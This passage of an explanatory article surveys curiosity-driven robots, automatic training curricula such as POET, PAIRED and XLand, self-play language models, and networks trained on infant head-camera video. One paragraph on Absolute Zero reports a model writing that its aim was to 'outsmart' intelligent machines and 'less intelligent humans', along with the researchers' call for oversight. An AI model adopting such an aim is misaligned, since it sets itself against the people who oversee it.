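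In the run that the team describes in detail, the dog first moved at random, then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, mostly at empty air, and then bashed just as aimlessly. It went back to looking, this time around one of the toys. Then it began to bite the toy that could be bitten, and finally to bash the toy that could be bashed, while facing it so that the dog could detect the movement.

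A single run takes most of a day, so the team recorded several thousand of the dog's actions, trained a simulator on them, and ran the experiment 200 times in simulation. The dog went through a period of regularly biting successfully in every run, and of regularly bashing successfully in 78% of them. In 34% of runs it followed the whole sequence, looking first and then biting and bashing aimlessly before doing either with good aim. Some runs reversed the order of biting and bashing. The team compares this to infants, some of whom crawl before they can sit.

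Oudeyer (2017) later wrote in *What do we learn about development from baby robots?* that the engineer had programmed neither the activities nor their timing and order. This is true of the timing and order, but the bite and the swing were ready-made movements. The designers also influenced the order unintentionally. Looking takes two numbers to control, biting three and bashing four, and the dog tended to take them up in that sequence. *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* adds two further criticisms, that the dog acted at random remarkably often and that it considered only the reward for its next action. Such a learner won't cross a boring room to get to an interesting toy. Oudeyer and colleagues had limited the dog to the next reward to make the results easier to interpret, and they also made sure that the toys came to rest before each new action.

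The team counted a new stage whenever the dog concentrated on a new combination of action and target, a criterion much easier to meet than Piaget's.

Whether babies follow the same rule is a separate question, and the team did not present the dog as a model of human development. Bownds (2026), in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, reprints the abstract of a study by Poli and colleagues, who tested curiosity in 275 infants and then built it into networks that chose among 20 tasks. He cautions that finding some brain-like properties in networks doesn't prove that infant brains develop by the same algorithm.

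### From predictions to goals

The dog could learn what happens when it bites, but it could not set itself the goal of getting the toy into its mouth and then look for a way to do it. Later robots could do something like this. They chose an outcome, tried to bring it about and measured how far they had missed. *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines* explains that learning progress can mean an improvement either in predictions or in "competences to reach goals". The formula is the same for goals, except that the size of the miss replaces the prediction error.

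A robot arm might choose its own targets to reach for. If its average miss on the left side of a table falls from 12 centimetres to 7, that side scores 5. Targets beyond its reach score 0, as static does, because its miss stays at 40 centimetres. The arm therefore practises on the left.

Curiosity about goals saves a lot of effort when a robot has a complicated body. An arm with many joints can put its hand in the same place in countless ways. A robot that is curious about predictions may study thousands of these postures, while one curious about goals needs only one working posture for each place.

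Ngo, Luciw and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence-based progress-driven self-generated goals for skill acquisition in developmental robots*, let a robot set its own goals based on its confidence in its predictions. The program checks statistically whether it can already predict the outcome in each situation, and tries out the situations where it can't. In related work by Ngo's group, a robot arm learned to build a tower although nobody rewarded it for stacking. But programmers had already written its routines for picking things up and putting them down, and had decided which features of the camera image it would use. A robot like this chooses what to practise, but only from options that people have defined, which is why other researchers have worked on algorithms that also invent the tasks.

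### The Okinawa robots

Turing wanted the teacher to move from rewards to language as early as possible. Tinker, Doya and Tani, at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan, tested whether curiosity helps a robot learn actions and sentences together (*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, 2025).

Their simulated robot resembles a small truck with a crane. It has two driven wheels, an arm with two joints, 16 touch sensors and a camera of only 16 by 16 pixels. At the start of each attempt it receives a command such as "push left red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. The team trained the robot on 60 of them and kept the other 120 for testing. The robot got an outside reward for carrying out the command. A second voice named whatever it had just done, even if it had not followed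 the command.

Curiosity here measures how much a new sensation changes the robot's beliefs, which is different from surprise or learning progress. If p is the robot's probability for each possibility beforehand and q its probability afterwards, the reward is the sum of q × log(q/p) over all possibilities. If the robot starts out thinking a dumbbell is equally likely to roll or stay put, and a push leaves it 90% sure that dumbbells roll, the reward is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If the robot was already 90% sure and stays that way, the reward is zero.

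After 60,000 attempts, the curious robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never trained on. Robots without curiosity, which still got the outside reward and a bonus for varied movement, managed 41%, but they reached 80.8% after training for twice as long. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity makes learning faster but is "not strictly necessary". The rest of the design mattered too, since a conventional reinforcement learner that did not predict its own sensations succeeded at almost none of the untrained commands.

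Halfway through training, the curious robots kept knocking things over without being commanded to. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* describes this as play-like behaviour that helped them learn. The robots succeeded on the trained commands first and on new combinations later. Pushing left and right took longest to learn, while the other four actions developed at about the same speed. This only partly matched the team's expectation that simple actions would come before complex ones.

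Robots with a smaller vocabulary did much worse on new combinations. After training on 16 of 48 possible commands, they succeeded at only 29% of the rest. The team attributes this to the language being less varied. But each word also appeared in fewer training commands, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of the number of different examples.

In the last experiment, the team swapped the meanings of two commands. "Watch magenta pillar" now earned a reward only if the robot went near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine out of ten robots got better at these exceptions, then worse, then better again. Children do something similar when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. The robots may have got worse because they were applying the general rule to the exceptions. Midway through training, the internal representations of the robot examined most closely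 grouped the magenta command with all the other "watch" commands. By the end, they grouped it with the "be near" commands. Recovery was uneven, with final success on the exceptions averaging 51% and ranging from 5% to 90%.

The dip closely resembles the one seen in children, but it is poor evidence for curiosity. As Tinker and colleagues note, researchers had already found the same curve in networks that learned English past tenses. Those networks had no bodies and chose nothing for themselves. One of the researchers on the robot study told OIST that the curious robots achieve "what appears to be a genuine understanding of language". That is a generous description of robots that needed 60,000 attempts to learn 17 words and phrases, and the senior author, Jun Tani, stresses in the same account that they don't think like children.

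### More things to do

One simple rule can make a robot go through stages that nobody programmed. In experiments that compared curious learners with incurious ones, the clear gain was that the curious learners needed less data. None of these experiments tested whether skills a robot chose to practise survive later training better.

The worlds were also tiny, and learning progress takes longer to measure in bigger ones because a learner has to try each activity repeatedly. With the settings of the 2007 experiments, a full estimate takes about 40 attempts per activity. The dog could do that in minutes for its handful of activities. A thousand activities would take 40,000 attempts, or about 11 hours at one second each, and by then the first estimates would be out of date. The program had enough memory for long runs. Oudeyer and colleagues calculated that it could store three million experiences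 and still make predictions within milliseconds. That is about 34 days of the dog's life, much longer than it would need to run out of things to do on its mat.

A learner that sees through a camera also rarely sees the same image twice, so it is unclear which past errors to compare. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) use two neural networks. One predicts the next image. The other learns to estimate how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is that estimate minus the actual error. Their agent explored more of a simulated 3D maze with noise than its rivals did and scored higher in Atari games. Hou and colleagues still describe exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes another reward based on falling errors and tests it in a grid of 900 cells, half of which show only static.

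## Can training tasks grow along with the learner?

The robot dog's play mat never changed, so the dog was bound to run out of things to learn there. One way to avoid this is an automatic curriculum, in which an algorithm chooses the next tasks during training based on what the learner can do. In many systems the algorithm also creates the tasks, so it can give the learner experiences that didn't exist when training began, which reordering a fixed set of texts can't do.

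At any given moment, most possible tasks would teach a learner almost nothing, because it either always fails them or has already mastered them. The training algorithm has to keep finding tasks between these extremes as the learner improves.

### Obstacle courses that evolve

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues at Uber's AI laboratory (2019), evolved obstacle courses alongside the simulated walkers that had to cross them. Each walker is a flat figure with two legs, four motors and ten distance sensors, controlled by a small neural network. It earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A short list of numbers sets the height of a course's stumps, the width of its gaps, the size and number of its steps, and the roughness of its ground.

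A run of POET starts with one untrained walker on flat ground. The program trains each walker on its own course by testing 512 slightly altered copies of its network and shifting the weights towards the copies that scored well. From time to time it also makes altered copies of any course whose walker scores at least 200. It keeps a new course only if the walker that will start there scores between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it favours courses unlike earlier ones. It also tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better.

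When Wang and colleagues switched these exchanges off, POET never solved a course in their hardest category. In one run with the exchanges on, the walker on the flat course had learned to shuffle forward without standing up. An altered copy of the course had small stumps, and the walker there kept stumbling until, after several hundred rounds of training, it stood up and jumped. The program then tried this walker on the flat course, where it replaced the shuffler. After equal amounts of training there, the upright walker scored 349 and the shuffler 309.

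They also trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had invented and solved. A walker needed 230 points to succeed. On three of these courses, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the walkers had learned to stop before the first dangerous obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. A conventional curriculum, which made the course harder step by step from flat ground to the target, often worked for the easiest targets but fell well short on the harder ones.

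This suggests that a direct sequence of ever harder lessons can miss skills that a learner needs, but the comparison is biased towards POET. Every target was a course that POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a course that somebody else has picked. The conventional curriculum got as much training as POET had used on the target and its ancestors, but that amount excludes POET's training on all the other branches. One run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. It produced a collection of specialist walkers, each trained for its own course, rather than one that could handle them all. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which describes the successor, reports that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

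### Choosing worlds by regret

POET's engineers had to pick the limits of 50 and 300 by hand. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) looked for a rule that would adjust the difficulty automatically. They worked mainly with mazes and found problems with two simpler ways to generate them. A program that places walls at random rarely produces anything like a maze. A network rewarded whenever the learner fails soon starts walling in the goal, and the learner can't learn anything from a maze that is impossible to solve.

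Their method, PAIRED, uses regret, which is the difference between the best score possible in a world and the score the learner gets. Since nobody usually knows the best possible score, PAIRED trains a rival player on the same worlds and uses its score instead:

regret = rival's score − learner's score

Another network builds each maze by placing the learner, the goal and then the walls, one at a time. The builder and the rival both receive the regret as their reward, and the learner receives minus the regret. Here is an invented example in which a player scores more for reaching the goal quickly.

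| Maze | Rival's score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short detour round a wall | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long labyrinth | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A builder rewarded for the learner's failures would do equally well with the labyrinth and the walled-in goal, but one rewarded for regret does best with the short detour, the easiest maze that the rival can solve and the learner can't. Once the learner masters the detour, its regret there falls to zero, and the labyrinth becomes the builder's best choice. Dennis and colleagues compare this to psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of things a child can't yet do alone but can do with help.

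They also proved a result about robustness. Suppose training reaches an equilibrium, in which the learner can't do better by changing its behaviour, and the builder and rival can't do better by changing theirs together. Then the learner's largest regret across all possible worlds is as small as it can be. If the rewards also clearly separate success from failure, and some single way of behaving succeeds in every world where success is possible, the learner will succeed in all of them. But training of this kind doesn't always reach an equilibrium, so this robustness isn't guaranteed.

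In practice the gains were modest. The team tested learners on human-designed mazes that none of them had trained on. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED learners reached the goal in 40% of attempts, learners whose builder had been rewarded for their failures in 10%, and learners trained on random worlds in none. In another, called Maze, PAIRED learners succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two groups in none. Learners trained on random worlds did well enough on two easier tests with scattered blocks.

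### XLand

DeepMind (2021), Google's AI laboratory, noted that even AlphaZero, its program for chess, Go and shogi, trained separately on each game. Its next project aimed to produce a single agent that could play a vast range of games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, objects and goals. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see an opponent who is trying to hide. The agent has a first-person view of the world, receives its goal in coded form, and usually shares the world with other players who have their own goals.

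The program proposes tasks at random and tests each one by comparing ten rounds played by the agent with ten played by a control player that acts at random. It uses the task for training only if the agent seldom scores very high, the agent reliably beats the random player, and the random player does badly. One possible setting rejects any task on which the agent gets more than 450 of the 900 available points in even one round. The thresholds also change during training. Several agents train side by side with different thresholds, and when one is clearly better than another, the program copies the better agent's weights and a slightly altered version of its thresholds to the weaker one.

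The agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds over five generations. Each generation after the first started by imitating the best agent from the previous one. Each agent in the last generation had gone through 200 billion steps, which is roughly 850 years of play at XLand's normal speed of 900 steps in two minutes, so being raised this way did not make the agents as data-efficient as children.

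Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks it had not trained on. It scored in every task where a person could have, although a single moment of success in two minutes was enough to count. On a harder set of 42 tasks that the team had written by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag, the agent averaged at least 65% of what a perfect player could get.

Some of the agent's behaviour looks inventive. In a world with no ramp to the upper floor, a situation that never came up in training, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and climbed up. The team also suggests that the agent may simply have learned to move objects around when it doesn't know what to do.

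Two results bear more directly on the case for upbringing. When the team removed only the task filter, the agent's performance on its weaker games fell by about 65%. And when they trained the finished agent on a new task for about half an hour, it often improved drastically, while an agent that started from scratch often learned nothing. Turing had hoped to find this effect with addition and multiplication, though the experienced agent had also had vastly more training in total.

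DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand two years later. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes an agent called AdA that learns from its own mistakes within a task.

AdA may not know all the rules of its world in advance. If a yellow sphere touches a black cube, for example, both may vanish and a purple cube appear. AdA gets several tries at each task. The world resets between tries, but AdA's memory doesn't, so it can use one try to experiment and the next to apply what it found. Its weights stay fixed throughout a test. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes training AdA for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion, then testing it on 1,000 new ones. It did better with more tries on over 80% of them. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved about as quickly from one try to the next as human players did, though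 the humans played with a lagging display. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, such as one that required pushing one object with another, which rarely came up in training.

The team also trained agents on tasks drawn at random from the pool, and compared them with agents trained on tasks chosen by a filter like XLand's or by estimated regret. Both automatic curricula produced much better agents and needed less experience and computing. Under both, the tasks progressed from simple to complicated, although neither rule takes complexity into account. The team trained only one agent per condition, because it had seen little variation between repeated runs.

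### Random worlds as a rival

Automatic curricula look much better than chance in these results, but researchers who examined regret closely found a weaker case for them. True regret depends on the best possible score, so practical methods estimate it from the learner's own expectations. One common estimate, the positive value loss, measures how far the learner's rewards exceed its predictions. Another takes the learner's best score so far in a world and subtracts the score it now expects in that world.

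In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates in a simulator where a wheeled robot uses a laser sensor to find its way around obstacles. They collected 2,500 worlds, ranging from ones the robot never solved to ones it always solved. The estimate based on best scores did not correlate with how much the robot could still learn from a world, and rose slightly with how often it already succeeded there. The positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that the robot still spent much of its training on worlds it had already mastered.

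This helps explain why training on random worlds is so hard to beat. When four robots had to navigate at once, the leading curriculum methods did no better than training on random worlds. With one robot, all the methods had similar average success. In a standard set of small mazes, most did about equally well on the hand-made tests.

Rutherford and colleagues don't conclude that the idea of regret is wrong. When they restricted training to solvable worlds, where they could measure something close to true regret, choosing by regret worked well. Their own method drops regret and picks worlds that the learner solves only sometimes. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, a world's score is

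learnability = p(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that an attempt gives the learner a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much room it has to improve. A world the learner solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores zero. With the usual settings, the program tries the learner on 5,000 random worlds, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and fills half of each training batch from those and the other half with random worlds.

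The benefit showed up mainly in the worst cases, which matter more than the average for judging how sturdy a learner is. The team tested each learner on 10,000 solvable worlds and looked only at the small fraction where it did worst. By this measure, learners trained on worlds they sometimes solved did best in all three settings where the team ran the test, even where the averages were nearly the same.

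The rule can favor tasks that are impossible to learn, as the noisy TV example shows. If a task asks the learner to guess a coin flip, p stays at 0.5 and the task keeps the highest possible score. A measure of learning progress would score it zero, since the learner never improves. Rutherford and colleagues avoided the problem by using only worlds without chance events and only tasks that end in success or failure.

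Their results don't overturn DeepMind's either. A random arrangement of obstacles is often a reasonable navigation exercise, while a random combination of goals, rules and opponents in XLand is usually far too hard or too easy. The value of a curriculum probably depends on how rare useful tasks are. Regret estimates also remain in use despite the criticism. The method in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still picks worlds by positive value loss, one such estimate, but also sends the learner back to earlier worlds to relearn what it has forgotten.

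### Models that write their own problems

All these learners started with random weights and learned in worlds that engineers had built. Since then, much of the interest has moved to language models, which can write a new task in words or code. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a single model that both sets programming problems and solves them. Each problem is based on a short program, its input and its output. The model must predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples and a description.

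The model sees a few earlier problems and writes a new one. A computer then runs the code to get the correct answer, so no human has to mark it. The computer rejects programs that don't run, use unsafe operations, or give different outputs on different runs. The last check avoids the "noisy TV" problem, in which a learner is drawn to randomness it can never learn to predict.

The model then tries to solve each problem several times. As solver, it earns 1 for a correct answer. As proposer, it earns

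reward = 1 − p if p is above 0, and 0 if p is 0

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Problems that are always solved or never solved earn nothing, and among the rest, harder ones earn more. Because p comes from a limited number of attempts, a nearly impossible problem is a bad bet. With eight attempts, a problem whose true success rate is s earns (1 − s) − (1 − s)⁸ on average. This is highest when s is about 0.26, so the proposer does best with problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. The rule of Rutherford and colleagues would favour problems it gets right half the time.

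A version with seven billion weights, built on a model already specialised in code, gained about ten points on average across tests of mathematics and programming. It improved at mathematics even though it had practised only on code. It slightly outscored comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Larger starting models gained more than smaller ones.

While inventing a problem, one version, built on Meta's Llama model, wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and said that such systems still need oversight. One such sentence is poor evidence of a hostile goal, since the model's job was to write hard puzzles. But the rewards covered only difficulty and correct answers, so nothing in the training would have discouraged a hostile goal if the model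 had one.

The "zero" in the title means that people supplied none of the practice problems. Pretraining had already taught the model to read, write and program. A network with random weights would almost never write a program that runs, so it would have few or no problems to practise on. Absolute Zero therefore shows what a bulk-trained model can gain from setting its own exercises, but not whether such exercises could replace bulk training.

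The same is true of DeepMind's recent work. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that plays 3D video games by following instructions and is built on Gemini, Google's pretrained model. The team, which includes Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers behind POET, first trained the agent on recordings of people playing. In a new game, Gemini can then suggest tasks and score the agent's attempts, and the agent learns from this experience without further human demonstrations. This is close to what Ciria and Lara proposed for robots, a pretrained start followed by self-directed practice. Here, Gemini also acts as a teacher, and its pretraining already covers a great deal about games and human goals. Supporters of an "era of experience" expect learning from an agent's own experience to become the main phase of training.

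### When nobody supplies the building blocks

*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026), from the South Korean university KAIST, introduces a test that removes much of this head start. The learner sees pairs of small coloured grids, one before a change and one after. A hidden program makes each change, for example by rotating a shape and then moving it up. The learner isn't told which operations exist, how many the program used, or which pairs share a program. It has to work out the basic operations from these pairs, then combine them to explain longer changes.

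The test has eight levels with increasingly long programs. In each problem, the learner sees two to five pairs made by the same program and must give the program's result on another grid. At each level the learner can train on 250,000 pairs, and it moves on if it then solves at least 80% of 10,000 new problems. A learner that passes a level before training on it can skip the training. The four versions of the test range from a single object with eight operations to three objects with up to 14 operations and many ways to select which object changes.

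None of the seven main baselines got past Level 2. The best, a model called NEO that represents each change as a sequence of reusable steps, reached Level 2 only in the one-object versions. Another baseline, a standard network trained to predict grids piece by piece, clearly fit the examples without understanding them. After adjusting to the example pairs, it reproduced all of them in more than 99% of the one-object problems at Level 1, but got only about 7% of the new grids right.

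Bulk training didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model that had no training on the grids and no tools, solved 51% to 64% of a sample of 100 Level 1 problems in each version. Many of its wrong answers had the right shapes in the wrong places. It couldn't pass Level 1, but it solved 30% to 40% of the problems at Level 8, so it had some grasp of long programs.

To find out where the difficulty lies, Baek and colleagues built a diagnostic learner that can run every operation exactly from the start and only has to learn which ones to combine. In the simplest version it passed all eight levels, which suggests that discovering the operations is the main obstacle there. It passed five levels when new operations appeared along the way, and three when there were two objects. With three objects it failed Level 1, so even a learner that has the right operations can fail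 to find the right combination among those possible.

This learner's success is partly due to its design. Before any training, its search procedure already solved about 85% of the Level 1 problems with one object, and the team had chosen some settings by looking at results on the test problems. The baselines that trained on the grids were small networks, and each training run took less than a day on at most two graphics cards. These networks could also learn only by watching, whereas a child who wonders whether a shape was turned or flipped can pick it up and try.

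## What can a network learn from what a child sees?

Babies watch and listen long before they can pick up a shape and turn it over. Researchers have recorded some of what infants see and hear with head-mounted cameras, and have trained networks on the recordings. From this egocentric video, networks have learned common nouns used in a child's home and how objects move over a fraction of a second. They have had much less success at matching words to unfamiliar pictures or noticing physically impossible events.

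### The recordings

Most of this research uses two collections. For the older one, SAYCam, three children known as S, A and Y wore a head camera at home for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The organisers encouraged families to film one of those hours at a fixed time and the other at a random time (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025, *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*). The recordings total 472 hours, with 194 from S, 141 from A and 137 from Y (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*). If S was awake for ten hours a day, the camera recorded about 2.5% of S's waking hours in that period.

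The 2025 release of BabyView, the newer and larger collection, contains about 860 hours of video from some thirty children. Most were between five months and three years old, though about 100 hours come from a preschool. The camera has a taller field of view than SAYCam's, picks up speech more clearly and records the child's head movements.

Both collections look very different from the photographs that engineers normally use for training. The picture lurches and blurs whenever the child moves, hands and furniture block the view, and the same few rooms keep reappearing. Standard image-learning methods do much worse on such video than on tidy sets of photographs.

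### One child's first words

Babies start to connect words with things at six to nine months. Psychologists disagree about whether babies need inborn assumptions about what words can mean, or can learn just by noticing which words and sights occur together. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (*Science*, 2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues tested the second possibility by training a network on 61 hours of video from S's camera, recorded when S was 6 to 25 months old.

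The network received the speech as text that people had already transcribed. The team paired each utterance with still frames from about the same moment. One part of the network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance by averaging the lists for its words. The image part had already been trained on the same child's video, without any words.

Training pushed the two lists closer together when the frame and the utterance belonged together, and further apart when they didn't. Researchers call this contrastive learning. In a batch of N pairs, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between frame i and utterance j, multiplied by a constant. The network's probability for the correct utterance is

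pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

and the loss is −log pᵢ, the same form as in the pretraining of a language model. Suppose a frame shows a ball, and its similarities to "throw the ball", "time for lunch" and "where are your shoes" are 2, 1 and 0. Then p is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or about 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. Training also runs the comparison the other way, from each utterance to all the frames. A single frame can't show whether "ball" means the ball, the carpet or the child's foot. But the carpet also turns up with many other utterances, so over thousands of pairs the ball becomes the best match.

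Vong and colleagues tested the network by giving it a word and four frames from the child's videos, from which it had to pick the frame that matched the word. It was correct in 61.6% of trials across 22 categories, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on a very large set of captioned pictures from the web, scored only 66.7% on the same test, partly because categories such as "floor" and "hand" are ambiguous in these frames. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that current models "don't need as much input as they're getting".

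This is strong evidence that simple association can teach some nouns from very little data. It's weaker evidence that the learning is robust, because the test frames came from the same home as the training frames. The network did only modestly well on 64 other categories in pictures from elsewhere. It also had an easier task than a baby, who has to find the words in a stream of sound.

The result might have depended on one talkative household, so Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used speech recognition software to transcribe all three children's recordings, which gave them 266,000 utterances. A network trained on the automatic transcripts of videos that people had already transcribed scored 56.9%, not far below the original network's score. Another network, trained only on videos of S that contained none of the test frames, scored 57.1%, so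 the original network can't simply have memorised particular scenes.

Vong and Lake then trained separate networks on each child and tested them on 41 categories that all three children had encountered. The best networks for S, Y and A scored 51%, 49% and 43%. Chance was again 25%, so the finding holds for all three children. After watching some of A's videos, the researchers suspected that A's network did worst because the parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. Replacing the averaging of words with a more powerful language network made little difference.

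### Most speech is about something else

A's parents were not unusual. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, measured how often speech in 19 BabyView families matched what the child's camera recorded. They used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched the frames recorded during it. To check the scores, they asked 80 adults to match utterances with frames. The adults did better on pairs CLIP had rated higher.

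Only 12.6% of utterances closely matched what the child was seeing, with the share nearer 8% in some families and 16% in others. "There's your green chair" scored high, while a remark about the cows the child would see in Ohio scored low. People could sometimes match an utterance to a view when CLIP had rated the pair poorly, so the true share may be somewhat higher. A child who assumes that people are naming what is in front of it will still be wrong most of the time.

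In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, tested what this does to learning. They quote Turing's proposal for a child machine at the start of the paper. The team trained the same networks on four collections: head-camera video from adults, instructional web videos, captioned photographs, and BabyView. They used roughly similar numbers of pictures and sentences from each to make the comparison fair.

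Their alignment score measures how much the true pairing of pictures and sentences differs from a random one. A pretrained network such as CLIP rates the similarity of every true pair, which produces a distribution of ratings P. The researchers then shuffle the sentences and rate the new pairs, which produces a second distribution Q. If M is the average of P and Q, the score is

A = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

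where each sum runs over all possible ratings. A score of 0 means that true pairs look just like random ones, and a score of 1 means that the two sets of ratings never overlap.

The captioned photographs scored 0.916, the instructional videos 0.193, the adults' video 0.017 and BabyView 0.012. If every pair were rated either "high" or "low", a score of about 0.92 would mean that 99% of true pairs and 1% of shuffled pairs rated high. A score of 0.012 would mean something like 63% of true pairs and 50% of shuffled ones. With a second rating network, built for video, BabyView scored 0.059 and the captioned photographs 0.969, so the gap doesn't depend on the choice of network.

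In the final test, a network must match words and sentences with pictures, and guessing would score 50%. The test covers nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction, and uses words from each network's training data.

| Training data | Contrastive network | Captioning network |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
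| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The photographs differ from BabyView in many ways besides alignment. They are sharper and more varied, and their captions are about twice as long as the average utterance. To isolate the effect of alignment, Lin and colleagues kept the photographs but shuffled different shares of the captions so that they no longer matched. The contrastive network scored 66.5% with no captions shuffled, 65.9% with 25% shuffled, 64.6% with 50%, 61.2% with 75% and 48.8% with all of them shuffled.

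This shows that a network needs some correct pairs, and Lin and colleagues take it as proof that alignment drives the result. But the decline is surprisingly gentle. A network that saw three wrong captions for every right one still did far better than any network trained on BabyView. Mismatched speech can explain BabyView's low score only if fewer than one in four of its pairs are useful, by a wide margin, or if those pairs are much less clear than the correct captions in this test. BabyView's blurred pictures, short utterances and repeated rooms may also account for some of the gap.

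The low score is compatible with the earlier success with S because the two tests measure different things. The 2024 test used frequent nouns and frames from the child's own home, while the Meta test includes rare words and whole sentences, with pictures in both realistic and cartoon styles. A two-year-old can recognise both a real ball and a drawing of one, but a network can learn what S's ball looks like on S's carpet without learning to recognise a drawing of a ball.

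These methods of training on pictures and speech together didn't improve the separate skills much either, although many psychologists expect sight and language to strengthen each other in children. The contrastive network's language part scored 72.4% on tests of grammar and meaning after training on BabyView's transcripts alone, and 71.4% after further training with the pictures.

### Learning how things move

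*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford network that learned about motion, depth and objects from BabyView video, without labels or speech.

The network learns by filling in the missing parts of a picture. Each training example is a pair of frames taken between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart, each cut into 1,024 small square patches. The network receives all of the first frame but only a random 10% of the second, and predicts the rest. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones.

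The network has to take colours and shapes from the first frame, because the few visible patches of the second show too little of the scene. It can use those patches to work out how things have moved. If one patch shows the rim of a mug slightly further to the right than before, the rest of the mug has probably moved right as well. Showing the network just 1% of the second frame cut its error on the hidden parts by 65%, and showing it 10% cut the error by 90%.

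After training, the network can only predict frames. To get anything else out of it, the researchers change its input slightly, compare the new prediction with the old one, and combine the differences into an answer. They call these steps perturb, compare and aggregate.

Suppose the task is to find the outline of a mug on a table. The program copies one patch of the mug and places it 30 pixels further right in the second frame, which is otherwise almost entirely hidden. It also leaves the corners visible and unchanged to show that the camera hasn't moved. In the videos the network learned from, the parts of a solid object move together, so the network predicts a frame in which the whole mug has shifted 30 pixels and the table has stayed put.

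Next, the program measures how far each point has moved between the real picture and the predicted one. To do this, it paints a white dot on a point in the first frame, runs the network with and without the dot, and finds where the two predictions differ most. A dot on the mug's handle reappears 30 pixels to the right, and a dot on the table stays where it was.

Finally, the program keeps the points that moved further than a threshold. It repeats the imagined push in eight directions and combines the results into one outline. The robot Cog found the edges of objects in much the same way, but it had to push them with a real arm.

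The white dot can also be used to track motion between two successive frames, and to measure depth by comparing the views of a left and a right eye, because near points shift more between the two views than distant ones.

Aw and colleagues also trained the same network on about 7,000 hours of much more varied video, and compared both versions with systems trained on labelled examples. These results are for the larger of their two network sizes, which has about a billion weights.

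| Task | Children's video | Varied video | A leading labelled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking points between two frames | 65.0% | 74.0% | 62.5% |
| Judging which of two points is further away | 89.3% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Outlining objects (overlap with the correct outline) | 50.0% | 61.0% | 62.2% |
| Predicting what a moving hand does to objects | 95% | 100% | none |

The last task is a physics test that the team made for the purpose. A hand moves one or two objects on a table, for instance by pushing one into another or pulling away a support. Given the starting picture and the hand's new position, the network predicts the rest of the new scene. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to what happened than to the starting picture. This is a low bar because a blurred object in roughly the right place can pass.

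The team then trained a network on only 132 hours of data from a single child, filmed between the ages of 9 and 30 months. It did about as well on most tasks as the network trained on all 34 children. One home seems to provide enough data for this kind of knowledge, since children and furniture move according to the same mechanics everywhere. Learning to recognise dogs in general, by contrast, requires seeing many dogs.

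### Once through, in order of age

Most training shuffles the data and often repeats it many times, while a child experiences each day once. Aw and colleagues showed a network the single child's video once, in order of the child's age, to test whether it could learn that way without forgetting. They shuffled ten-second clips only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day, to roughly imitate how memory and sleep may mix recent experiences.

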